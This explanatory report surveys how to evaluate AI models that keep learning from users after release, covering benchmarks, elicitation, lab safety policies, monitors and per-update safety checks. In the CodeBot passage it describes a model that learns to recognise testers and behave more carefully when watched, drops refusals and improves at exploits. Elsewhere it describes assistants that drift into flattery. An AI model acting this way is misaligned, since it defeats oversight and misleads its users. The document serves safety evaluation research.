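The rule of three needs a random sample of real users' models, which is hard to get because the models are private. Evaluators will often have to use simulated users or volunteers instead.

If 3,000 simulated users produce no failures, the 0.1% bound applies to the population that the simulator generates, not necessarily to the provider's customers. The effective sample can also be much smaller than 3,000. If a language model generates the users by varying 20 character descriptions, and the variations hardly affect the results, the evaluator has closer to 20 independent trials. The bound for 20 trials without a failure is about 14%.

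Simulated users are better for finding failures than for ruling them out. An evaluator can simulate a user who complains at every refusal, or a developer whose code is full of security holes, without waiting for one to turn up in a random sample. If the updated model fails, the evaluator learns that the update rule can produce a bad model from that kind of data, but not how many real users supply such data.

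Volunteers' models have real histories, but volunteers are a self-selected sample. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 20% of them are willing to let an evaluator test their models, and tests of 3,000 models from that group find no failures. This limits the failures among the 20 million willing users to about 20,000, but sets no limit for the other 80 million. If 1% of the other users' models fail, that is 800,000 failures. People who use an assistant for something embarrassing or illegal are probably less likely to volunteer, and their models may be the most likely to have learned something dangerous.

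The evaluator can compare volunteers with everyone else on things the provider already knows, such as how much they use the product, and reweight the results to correct for those differences. This doesn't correct for differences in what people talk about if the provider has no access to the conversations.

### What personalisation benchmarks measure

*PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for personal models, uses data labellers in place of ordinary users. It draws on existing collections of texts that several people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or humour, and includes only tasks on which people disagreed a lot, so a model has to tailor its answers to each user. The benchmark has 13 tasks and about 15,000 users. Its main score is accuracy averaged over the users in each task, then over the tasks.

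With Flan-T5, an open Google model, prompting with a few of the user's own labels scored 47.9% on average. LoRA scored 59.5%, and an older kind of adapter, which adds small extra layers to the network, scored 64.4%. These averages combine very different samples. One hate-speech task has 7,912 users with about 17 examples each, and another has 18 users with about 4,800 each. On one humour task, prompting already scored 97.1%, which left little room for improvement, and the best adapter scored 97.2%. Clarke and colleagues also removed labellers who had few examples or whom they judged unreliable, so the scores are weak evidence about occasional or careless users.

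Sui and colleagues recently used LaMP to test LINEUP, a method that trains a set of adapter parts shared by all users, chooses a few of them for each request, and fits only eight numbers for each person. They tested it on six tasks, with people whose data had not been used to train the shared parts, and it had the best average on all 12 measures. Some margins were small. On news sorting, with 49 users, LINEUP scored 82.2% and the next best method scored 81.8%.

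The paper gives a margin of ±0.5 points for LINEUP's score on that task, but this is the variation between three training runs on the same 49 people. It doesn't show how much the score would change with 49 different people. If users differ by 10 points, as in the earlier example, the error from the choice of people is about 1.4 points for each score. That error should be smaller for the difference between two methods tested on the same people, but the paper doesn't report it for these results.

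Sui and colleagues also varied how much of each user's history LINEUP could use. On news sorting, the shared model scored 78.3%. LINEUP scored 80.6% with one past item from the user and 82.2% with the full history, which averaged 220 items. More than half of the gain came with the first item.

*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) criticises earlier work on personalisation for reporting only overall accuracy. That is mostly fair, but the study of Amazon reviews also reported how many of its 512 test users got better results than with one shared adapter. In one comparison, using Google's Gemma 3 1B, adapters trained separately for each user improved word overlap for 60% of users, and adapters from a hypernetwork improved it for 77%. When the researchers instead measured how well the model predicted each user's real text, separate training helped 100% of users and the hypernetwork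 only 40%. Someone choosing between the two methods would first have to decide which measure matters more.

The share of users who improve is also hard to interpret, because each user had only 12 test examples. If personal training did nothing, about half the users would still appear to improve by chance. A figure of 60% is therefore much weaker evidence than it sounds, and the same study's 49% to 55% on writing titles for academic papers could mean almost no benefit. Small effects seem common. *ProTTT* (2026), which proposes a different way to store what a model learns about a user, found that separately trained LoRA adapters gave relatively small gains on its benchmarks.

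It would help to know which users benefit. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), a method for deciding what an assistant should remember, split 20 simulated users into four groups by how often their preferences changed and how much they used the assistant. Users with stable preferences gained more from personal rules, which surprised the researchers. Each group had only about five simulated users, so a larger study would need to test whether this holds for real users.

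### Testing whether a system learns

LaMP and PEFT-U give a system a person's history and then test the system. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests with a fixed history mostly show whether a system can remember and use what it was given. Such tests usually can't show that the system acquired a new ability during the test.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built for that purpose. It has six tasks: working in an unfamiliar codebase, finding free radio channels, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying a database, playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits, and predicting sales. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that the system can discover only by working through them. In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure names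 and scores higher for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system learned becomes wrong.

Stringing together questions from ordinary benchmarks wouldn't work, because their designers make the questions independent of one another, so solving the first 20 gives no help with the next. A high total score wouldn't prove learning either. As Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, explains, a strong model can get one without improving at all. The benchmark therefore runs every system twice, once with its memory intact and once with a reset before each problem. The difference between the two average scores is the gain, which the researchers divide by the room for improvement:

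normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If we treat the base model as the version without memory in the two-product example, product A's normalised gain would be 4.5/30, or 15%, and product B's would be 15/38, or 39%.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory system, using models from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history left in its context window did best, with a normalised gain of 25.4%. More elaborate memory systems mostly did worse, and the most expensive, ACE, cost $62.80 per run for a gain of 8.6%. No system learned much on the disease task.

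The ranking of systems sometimes depended on whether they were compared by overall score or gain. With a notepad as memory, GPT-5.4 had the higher overall score, 8.0% against 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude had the higher gain, 18.2% against 7.8%. Only the difference in gain exceeds the margin of error. However, a system can also get a large gain by doing badly without memory. On the database task, even the best system's score without memory often fell to zero, which accounts for much of its gain there.

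All 12 systems stored what they learned as text, so the results don't show how well models learn by changing their weights. Asawa plans to add systems that do this. The same comparison would work for those systems if the evaluator restored the original weights before each problem in the second run. Each comparison would still measure one learner on one kind of work, so a provider would need many comparisons, with different users' data, to learn how gains vary across its customers.

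### Scoring each update against the model in service

*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, has the most careful treatment so far of whether updates make a deployed model better. The researchers updated two trained planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path, on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group after another. A provider of personal models also needs to know whether an updated model is better than the one people already had, although these planners are not per-user models and the researchers created the sequence by rearranging existing recordings.

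They compared every result with the starting checkpoint, which represents the model in service. This baseline made a large difference for one planner, PlanTF. Its backward transfer, the measure of forgetting that Paula and colleagues used, was −0.007 on a driving score from 0 to 1, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the final models scored 0.135 below the starting checkpoint. Backward transfer measures only the change after the model has learned each group, and most of the damage had happened by then.

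Li and colleagues also counted individual cases. Over 12 runs with 56 test scenes each, the updated PlanTF models failed 146 times on scenes that the starting checkpoint had passed, and passed 56 times on scenes it had failed. Some of these changes are due to chance, since pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed had different outcomes on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenes. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the number of lost cases with this variation between seeds. For a personal model, counting individual cases would give the user a list of things the model no longer gets right, which is more useful than an average.

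Whether an update appeared to help could depend on the measure. One test that takes little compute compares the planned path with the path a human driver took. PlanTF improved on that test in 6 of 12 runs, but it drove worse in simulation in all 12. A small test set could also miss a loss. The other planner, updated with some rehearsal of earlier scenes, seemed to perform about as well as before on 56 scenes, scoring 0.828 compared with 0.823 originally. On 630 scenes, its score fell from 0.851 to 0.820.

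Li and colleagues ranked four training methods by their final results and found that the ranking depended more on the order of the training data than on the random seed. They compared rankings on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement between two seeds was 0.95 for one planner and 0.84 for the other. Agreement between the original data order and its reverse was 0.41 and −0.03, respectively. Different users' data arrives in different orders, so an update rule that looks safe on one sequence may still harm a user whose data arrives in another.

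### When the test becomes training data

Unlike a frozen model, a model that learns from its conversations may also learn from the test. Chan warns that models may adapt to repeated evaluations, especially when the feedback is implicit and becomes part of what they learn from.

With nightly training like that of Dennis and colleagues, the evaluator's questions would become part of the day's conversations, and the system would write practice material about them overnight. The next month, the model would do better on those questions without being better at anything else. The test can also distort the model. If the user sends 50 messages a day and the evaluator adds 1,000 questions, the test supplies about 95% of that day's material. In a system such as COPE, which also trains weights that all users share, testing one person's model could slightly change everyone's.

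The simplest remedy is for the provider to freeze learning by switching off updates during the test and deleting the test conversations before training resumes. The provider also has to delete any notes the assistant made, or the assistant will see the questions again in them. But freezing doesn't work for measuring gain or the rate of improvement, because testing a frozen model can't measure how well it still learns.

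Testing a copy avoids that problem. The provider copies the user's adapter, notes, and any shared weights that learn, and the evaluator tests the copy, then deletes it. The copy can keep learning during the test without changing the user's own model. The files are small, but they contain traces of the user's private information, so evaluators need permission and secure access. The result applies only to the model as it was when copied. If the provider keeps the test conversations and later trains a new base model on them, the questions still leak.

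Fresh questions prevent a model from scoring well by remembering old answers, but they make changes harder to measure. The difference between two scores on separate sets of 600 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 4,800 new questions per test. The model can still learn something from new questions of a familiar kind, such as the expected answer format, and its score may then rise without any improvement the user would notice.

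## What capability tests before release can still show

Before release there is only one model to test, and it isn't learning from users yet. Testers can spend weeks finding out whether it can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If it can't, the provider would like to conclude that the product will stay safe in these respects while people use it.

That conclusion depends on at least one of three premises. The first is that users get exactly the model that the testers had. The second is that users' models change too little after release to matter. The third is that the testers already trained the model to do as well as it could on the dangerous task, so nothing a user's model learns later will raise its performance above the test result. The provider of a frozen model can rely on the first premise, but a provider whose models train on their users' conversations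 has to show that the second or third holds.

### A test result that expires

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez, who also co-wrote the position paper by Pacchiardi and colleagues, describes how a government safety institute works. The institute receives a model M, tests it and writes a report, and then the developer releases M. If M keeps learning after release, Barez argues, users get M′ and then M″, which the report doesn't describe.

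The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Barez describes how the test results could become wrong within six months:

- Security researchers discuss flaws with CodeBot as part of their jobs, and it becomes better at exploiting them.
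- Users object to refusals, often with good reason. CodeBot learns that people who object are usually legitimate, so it refuses less.
- CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and behaves more carefully when it sees them.

All of these changes can happen without an attack on the system. The loss of refusals has the most evidence, including the experiments by Cao and colleagues with harmless training data. The other two changes seem more likely in a CodeBot that learns from everyone than in a personal model. A web designer's own assistant won't pick up exploits from other people's conversations, and it can't learn about testers unless they test that particular copy.

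Barez suggests several responses but says that none is fully developed. Regulators could require a model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state, but distance is a poor guide to harm. Paula and colleagues found that a model with a large drift score had improved. Developers could also separate the parts that learn from the parts that keep the model safe. Training only an adapter on a frozen base doesn't separate them enough to protect refusals, because the adapter's output still enters the model's calculations.

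He is more hopeful about interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent. If researchers knew the 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those instead of trying endless prompts. But checking the wrong feature could miss the damage. The probes that Cao and colleagues used still detected harmful requests in models that had mostly stopped refusing them.

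The essay establishes that a test result can expire, but not how fast. Barez writes that an evaluation has a "half-life", but nobody has measured one for a personal model.

### How small a change is small enough

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines a High threshold for each dangerous capability, and models above that threshold need strong safeguards before release. A footnote relies on fine-tuning usually changing capabilities only slightly. It says that versions OpenAI fine-tunes from a model below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that the capability has risen significantly.

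This is sensible for a handful of versions of a model that is far below the threshold, but a large population of models needs a wider margin. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on some test and the base model scores 40. After a year, users' models still average 40, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, roughly 430 in a million models are above 50. If the average has also risen by 2 points, the number is about 3,800. With no rise in the average, the provider would need a margin of about 14 points to expect fewer than one such model in a million. Real scores probably have a longer upper tail, because a few users work on exactly the subject the test covers.

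The leading models no longer have much margin below their developers' capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, which is above High. The footnote about fine-tuned versions doesn't apply to models at that level.

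A model's willingness to comply can also change a lot when its capability changes only a little, so a provider that wants to rely on small capability changes has to measure refusals separately.

### Training the model harder than any user will

Testers call the work of getting a model's best performance elicitation. It can include better prompts, tools, many attempts at each problem, and fine-tuning on the task itself. Let C be the score on a dangerous task, M* the version that the testers trained as hard as they could, and Mᵤ the model of user u at any later time. The test result is an upper bound if

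C(M*) ≥ C(Mᵤ) for every user u

Testers can measure only how well a model performs a task after they have prepared it themselves. They have to argue that no user's history will prepare a model for the task better than they did.

One objection is that users have more time than testers, though this makes little difference for most people. Someone who sends 50 messages a day, one of them about computer security, supplies 365 security messages a year. At that rate, it would take 55 years to match a tester who fine-tunes on 20,000 security examples. A full-time security researcher who sends 50 messages a day, all on the subject, would take 400 days. Testers can reply that a year of updates takes them only a few weeks to run, and that long sequences of updates can harm a model. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model's ability to learn new facts fell by about half over six batches. But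 testers can't easily speed up feedback from the real world, such as the results of a year of trying things on actual networks.

Users may also have data that testers lack. A biotechnology company's model could learn from unpublished laboratory notes, including those on all the failed experiments. If a hundred employees share the model, it could add danger even though the company already has the notes, because it could explain to a newcomer what only two specialists understood before. Testers can recruit specialists and write imitation notes, but they would be guessing at what the real ones contain.

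Dennis and colleagues estimated that the computing power for one person's updates costs $5 a night. That is $1,825 a year, and any serious testing organisation can spend more than that on one model. If a million people's conversations all train the same shared weights at that rate, the total is about $1.8 billion a year, which no tester will match. Separate personal models each use little computing power, but training results depend partly on chance, so the best of a million could still beat the testers' best run.

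The upper-bound argument is therefore quite good for an ordinary person's assistant, weaker for assistants used by specialists and companies, and poor for weights that learn from all users.

OpenAI's testers use the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and the policy gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if the company will release the weights. Even so, both the policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, describe a one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. For example, OpenAI first thought that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and needed more testing to conclude that it did.

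In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It also reported that it couldn't confidently predict how much safety margin a result left with the methods it had. Anthropic has had two years to improve those methods, but setting an upper bound on capability depends on knowing that margin.

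Even a sound upper bound covers only what users' models can do. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, so weakened refusals shouldn't invalidate its estimate of capability. They would weaken the case for its safeguards, because training a model to refuse is one of its defences against malicious users. The other defences, monitoring use and restricting access to trusted people, don't depend on what a user's adapter has learned.

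### What makes a laboratory test again

It would matter less that test results expire if something prompted a new test in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. The table compares this policy with OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Policy | What prompts a new assessment | Customer fine-tuning | Learning for each user |
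|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | The calendar, a significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't address | Switching it on can count as such a change | Not mentioned, but "significant new features" can count |
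| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | A material change in the model's capability or risk, plus a decision every six months | "Further post-training" can count | Not mentioned |

If OpenAI launched personal training, its policy would probably require one new assessment of the whole feature. It wouldn't require another after each night's updates unless somebody had reason to think a model had changed materially. That condition is partly circular, since the usual way to find out whether a model has changed is to test it. The lighter evaluations that OpenAI may run between full assessments have the same kind of trigger.

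Anthropic's reports cover all publicly deployed models, and the company expects to analyse similar ones together. It could decide to group a million personal models this way, though the policy doesn't specify how similar they must be. An older version of the policy suits continual learning better because it called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements from further training. Anthropic had lengthened that interval from three months because testing so often left too little time to test well. If testing a few models every three months was too much, a provider clearly can't fully assess every user's model.

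These policies are changing. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new *Preparedness Framework* was on the way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run, meaning training that rewards a leading model for good results. Small nightly updates to an adapter probably wouldn't count as such a run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A personal model that trains every night doesn't fit this sequence because it is in training and in public use at the same time.

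OpenAI already has a rule that when it accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them would no longer hold. An individual user's updates to the model would be an obvious condition to include.

### Testing how a model changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody can test every user's model after every update. They want evaluators to study trajectories, which are the sequences of behaviour that models pass through as they learn, and to do much of this work before release.

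They describe a system after turn t of session s by its internal state zₛ,ₜ, which includes its weights, its notes and the conversation so far. The probability of each possible answer to an input x is then

p(answer | zₛ,ₜ, x)

The state of a frozen system without memory never changes, but a learning system's state does, so the same question can get a different answer next month. The state is too large to be useful and can't be compared between systems, so the researchers replace it with a behavioural profile, bₛ,ₜ. The profile lists capabilities, such as how far ahead the system can plan, and propensities, or what it tends to do, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Psychologists similarly describe people by stable traits instead of by everything that has happened to them.

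Suppose a model at release scores 20 out of 100 for help with chemical synthesis and refuses 98% of harmful requests. After three months with one user, it scores 35 and refuses 91%. These two profiles are points on the model's trajectory. A profile doesn't include individual facts the model has memorised, such as a password, or the tools and permissions it has. Evaluators have to track these separately because they can make a model more dangerous without changing its general abilities.

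Evaluators would first map the profiles a system can reach, then estimate how likely ordinary use is to lead to a bad one and how easily an attacker could push it there. They would build a sandbox, an isolated environment where many copies of the system learn in parallel over many sessions. Some copies would follow a script, some would talk to simulated users who react to their answers, and some would choose their own next task. Feedback could come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection.

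Simulated users who react are important because a model's answers affect what its user types next, which replaying old conversations would miss. Tests of self-driving software have the same problem. *ContinualDrive* points out that scoring plans against recorded driving can give a different result from carrying them out.

At regular intervals, the sandbox stops the copies from learning, tests them, and lets them continue. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested image classifiers after every training step and found that accuracy dropped sharply just after training moved to a new task, then recovered. Widely spaced tests can miss such drops. If a personal model trains only at night, a drop that recovers by morning does no harm, but it would matter for a model that updates every minute while people are using it.

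A sandbox large enough to be useful looks affordable. At $5 per user per night, training copies for 1,000 simulated users over 90 nights would cost $450,000. Testing each copy every ten nights would add 9,000 test sessions. If no copy failed, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of similar user histories that lead to a failure within 90 nights.

Continual Learning Bench, from Asawa and colleagues, already provides part of what a sandbox needs, and it accepts systems with any learning mechanism. But it measures task success, not whether a system has become less honest or more likely to help with an attack.

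### Forecasting where one user's model will go

After release, a predictive monitor trained on sandbox data would estimate how a particular user's model will change. One training example might contain a model's state on day 30, the conversations from days 31 to 60, and the profile that the evaluators measured on day 60. With enough examples, an ordinary machine-learning method could learn to predict the profile from the state and the conversations, without having to predict the model's future weights.

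Pacchiardi and colleagues want the monitor's probabilities to be calibrated, so that if it gives each of 1,000 models a 10% chance of trouble, about 100 of them get into trouble. They also want it to raise an alarm when a model is becoming hard to predict or when someone seems to be steering it deliberately. For ordinary use, they expect evaluators to rely mainly on the map from the sandbox, with forecasts as an early warning. Forecasting matters more against an attacker, because the evaluator needs to notice an unusual sequence of inputs as it happens.

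Bigelow and colleagues provide a modest example of a working monitor. They used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within a single conversation, where no weights change. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes something closer to a monitor for a deployed system, which would estimate risk from the system's visible behaviour alone. To validate it, the paper sensibly proposes that researchers change one component on purpose, check whether the matching risk estimate moves while the others stay put, and record how long detection takes and how often the alarm is false. An outside auditor without access to a user's weights would need this kind of monitor.

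### Small differences that grow

A monitor can forecast well only if similar models with similar users end up in similar places. Weather doesn't work like this. Meteorologists know the equations, but tiny errors in today's measurements grow until a long-range forecast is useless. Near the start, such an error grows roughly as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the initial error and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the speed of growth. If differences between two personal models doubled every night, an error of 0.1 points in the measured profile would reach 10 points in about 6.6 nights. Measuring ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 3.3 nights.

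Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos could occur in learning systems, because weight updates involve the kind of mathematics that can produce it, but they have no measurement showing that it does. Cao and colleagues found differences between random seeds after a single round of training, but chaos would require such differences to keep growing over later rounds.

Evaluators can demonstrate sensitivity with a single pair of nearly identical models that drift far apart. To rule it out, they would need a guarantee for every state that a deployed model might reach, including states that never came up in the sandbox.

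Sensitivity also makes it harder to judge how much evidence repeated tests provide. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers usually treat repeated trials as draws from a stable process, but an agent's early steps affect all its later ones. In a sandbox, nine tests of one simulated user's model all follow from the same early conversations, so they are much weaker evidence than tests of nine separate models.

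### End states that no test reached

A model can be easy to predict from any one starting point and still surprise its evaluators, because other starting points lead to different results. A Hopfield network, an early type of neural network, illustrates this. Suppose it stores one picture made of black and white dots. It settles on that picture if it starts with only a few dots wrong, but if most are wrong, it settles on the negative, with black and white swapped, which nobody stored. An evaluator who always started near the picture would never see the negative.

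An attractor is a state that a system settles into. A personal assistant could plausibly have two. If its user rewards agreement, its flattery earns approval, which makes it flatter more, but it may settle into frank answers if its user rewards corrections. Tests in a sandbox where all the simulated users like corrections would show only the frank behavior.

One model that settles into another attractor is enough to show that it exists, but showing that there are no more is extremely hard. If every copy in the sandbox ends up harmless, the system may be harmless, or a bad end state may occur only after an unusual history that nobody simulated. Chance events during learning can move a system out of a weakly stable state, and users' reactions can make a state harder to leave.

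Chaos and multiple end states are separate problems, and a system can have either, both or neither. Attackers make both worse because they can deliberately look for the unusual inputs, and the bad behaviour may last long after those inputs stop.

### Update rules that are easier to test

Developers could choose ways of learning that avoid these problems. The most direct suggestion by Pacchiardi and colleagues is a contractive update rule, which brings two models closer together whenever they learn from the same data:

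distance after the update ≤ k × distance before, with k < 1

With k = 0.9, a gap of 10 points shrinks to about 0.4 after 30 nights. Small errors fade, and models that receive the same data converge. But the rule also shrinks the differences that make each user's model personal. Anything a user taught the model a month ago would have lost about 96% of its effect unless it came up again. A provider could perhaps apply the rule to refusals and honesty but not to facts, if there is a way to separate them.

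They also suggest that a system stop accumulating experience after the period for which forecasts are reliable, and that an automatic circuit-breaker pause or reverse learning if a monitor can no longer track the system. The system's goals also matter. A system that seeks novelty visits more of its possible states, which helps with mapping them, but it is harder to predict than one that avoids surprise, which is steadier but can get stuck. The researchers acknowledge that all of these choices would be voluntary.

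### Objections and missing evidence

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there may be no general-purpose learning system that can avoid chaos and multiple end states, as some critics would say, but they argue that only experiments of the kind they propose could settle the question. Another objection is that testing before release is already hopeless because users build their own agents around a model. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this is a problem and see trajectory testing as part of the answer, since those agents learn too.

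Existing filters on a model's output will still catch plainly harmful text, but they may miss new abilities or notice them too late. This is the paper's reply to people who think the filters are enough, and it is fair. However, a filter that runs outside the user's model doesn't learn from the user, so the provider can test it once for everybody, at least for things like toxic language that look the same whichever model wrote them. The paper mentions this advantage only briefly.

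Evaluators already map a system's possible behaviour by fine-tuning and attacking models before release. The researchers accept that their aim is similar, but argue that current tests ignore what a system is likely to experience in use. In traditional online learning, researchers test after every update, which works for a system with a few well-defined tasks but not for a general assistant that learns separately for each user.

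These replies are reasonable, but several of them depend on experiments that nobody has published for models with personal weights. A small experiment would train two copies of a model on the same hundred nights of conversations, except for a single message, and measure whether the difference between the copies grows or fades. Repeating it with other random seeds would separate the effect of the message from ordinary training noise. A larger experiment would take the version that testers trained hardest, which is supposed to be an upper bound, and compare it with models that have learned from a year of real specialist work. Without that comparison, nobody knows how often a user's model would exceed the bound.

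It is also unknown whether a monitor that learned from simulated users can predict real ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's systems, which mostly learn by keeping notes. This is practical, but notes and weights may fail in different ways. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post that treats their levels of learning as possible milestones, does not settle the order in which they will arrive. If personal weights become common soon, evaluators will have had little practice with them.

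## Checking each update

Tests before release can't cover everything a user's model may learn later, so a provider could also test each update before the user gets it. Microsoft and OpenAI already do something like this for customers who fine-tune their models.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, an automatic filter searches the customer's training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, another system holds simulated conversations with the new model and measures how often its answers are harmful in the same categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. Customers don't pay for jobs that fail either check, and they can't change the thresholds.

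That guide names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it is probably a little old. Microsoft's newer *Customize a model with fine-tuning* still requires a safety evaluation before a customer can deploy the checkpoint from a paused job. Customers can also fine-tune a model they have already fine-tuned, which is the closest these services come to a model that keeps learning.

OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests of the finished model in 13 categories, including hate, instructions for self-harm, illicit advice and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and shows the customer which categories failed.

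Both companies check for harmful content, but their categories don't cover lost ability. The Llama model whose arithmetic score fell by half in the experiments by Paula and colleagues could therefore pass every check. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests.

OpenAI is closing its service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Customers' versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January 2027, when their base models retire. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to let existing customers of its own service train GPT-4.1 models until at least April 2027 and use them until October 2027.

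### When the check itself changes

In 2025, a developer reported on OpenAI's forum that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed the safety check. The developer then retrained with the same seed and settings on an older dataset that had passed before, and that model failed too. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply in the thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence and that new jobs should work.

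The two training runs may have differed slightly, since Microsoft warns that even the same seed and settings can occasionally give different results. But the reply suggests that the fault was on OpenAI's side, probably in the check. A provider that checks every update should therefore record which version of the check it used. It could also keep a few fixed models, some known to be sound and some known to be bad, and run them through each new version to see whether it fails a sound model or passes a bad one.

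### A million updates a night

Suppose a provider has a million users, every user's model trains every night, and the check wrongly blocks 1% of sound updates. It would then block about 10,000 sound updates a night. If these errors were random, each user would lose three or four nights of learning a year, which is tolerable. But they would probably affect some users much more than others. A nurse, a crime novelist and someone recovering from an eating disorder all have conversations that a filter for violence or self-harm will tend to flag, so their assistants might hardly ever learn.

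When bad updates are rare, most alarms are false. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to investigate fine-tuning jobs before deployment. The model caught 56.2% of harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one in 1,000 of the provider's million nightly updates is bad, a check with those rates would catch 562 bad updates, miss 438 and raise 9,990 false alarms each night. About one alarm in 19 would be correct. Reviewing every alarm for ten minutes would occupy about 220 people for an eight-hour shift.

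The detection rate depended heavily on what the AI auditor had to work with:

| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after training | 1.4% |
| A standard safety benchmark | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All the tools, including running its own code | 56.2% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. Egler and colleagues audited five ordinary jobs 20 times each, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one audit out of 100. At that rate, letting the auditor run code seemed to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at a false-alarm rate of 5% the two detection rates were nearly the same, 59.5% and 60.1%. The harmful jobs were also deliberate attacks. With a personal assistant, the more likely problem is harmless data that slightly weakens the model's safety, and those cases remained hard to judge.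 Some of the false alarms may have been correct, because ordinary training had weakened the safety of some of the ordinary models.

### What a full test costs

*Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, reports that a 2025 research seminar considered testing the whole model "computationally prohibitive" when developers adapt it repeatedly. Chan also thinks that current evaluations cost too much to run continually. Whether testing requires too much computation depends on the size of the update.

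Testing a small update can take more compute than making it. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 training examples. If each has 500 tokens and training goes through them three times, that is 75,000 tokens. Training takes roughly three times as much compute per token as running the model, so the update takes about as much compute as running the model on 225,000 tokens. The safety benchmark in the auditing experiment has 330 prompts. At 500 tokens for each prompt and answer combined, it takes 165,000 tokens, not counting the work of judging the answers. That is about three quarters of the compute used for the update, and a suite of 10,000 questions would take about 22 times as much as the update.

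Heavy updates, by contrast, take much more compute than the test suite. Dennis and colleagues trained on around 18,000 conversations per case, and recall kept improving until the eighth pass. If all the texts are the same length, eight passes take about 40 times as much compute as the suite's 10,000 questions. But no provider could repeat the human part of a release test every night, such as the weeks specialists spend trying to get dangerous help from the model.

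### Limits on how far the weights may move

If a provider knew a range of weights within which the model was certain to behave well, checking an update would only require comparing numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate such ranges. Write θ for the current weights and φ for the error on a test case, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A region T around θ is safe at level δ if

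E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

where E is the average over all the cases (x, y) that the task could produce. With δ = 0.1, every model in the region gets at least 90% right.

In the experiments, the region is a box that gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. For example, a toy model might have one weight, 0.5, and answer "yes" if the weight times the input exceeds 0.6. An input of 2 gives 1, so the answer is "yes". If the weight can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the result lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the answer is "yes" for every permitted weight. The method calculates ranges like this through all the layers of a network and counts the test cases that stay correct in the worst case. After any update, the system moves each weight that is outside its limits back to the nearest limit.

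The guarantee then holds for any user data and any training method. In-Cell Learning, from Liu and colleagues, also keeps weights within limits, but those limits come from rounding, and the model's scores dropped while its weights stayed within them.

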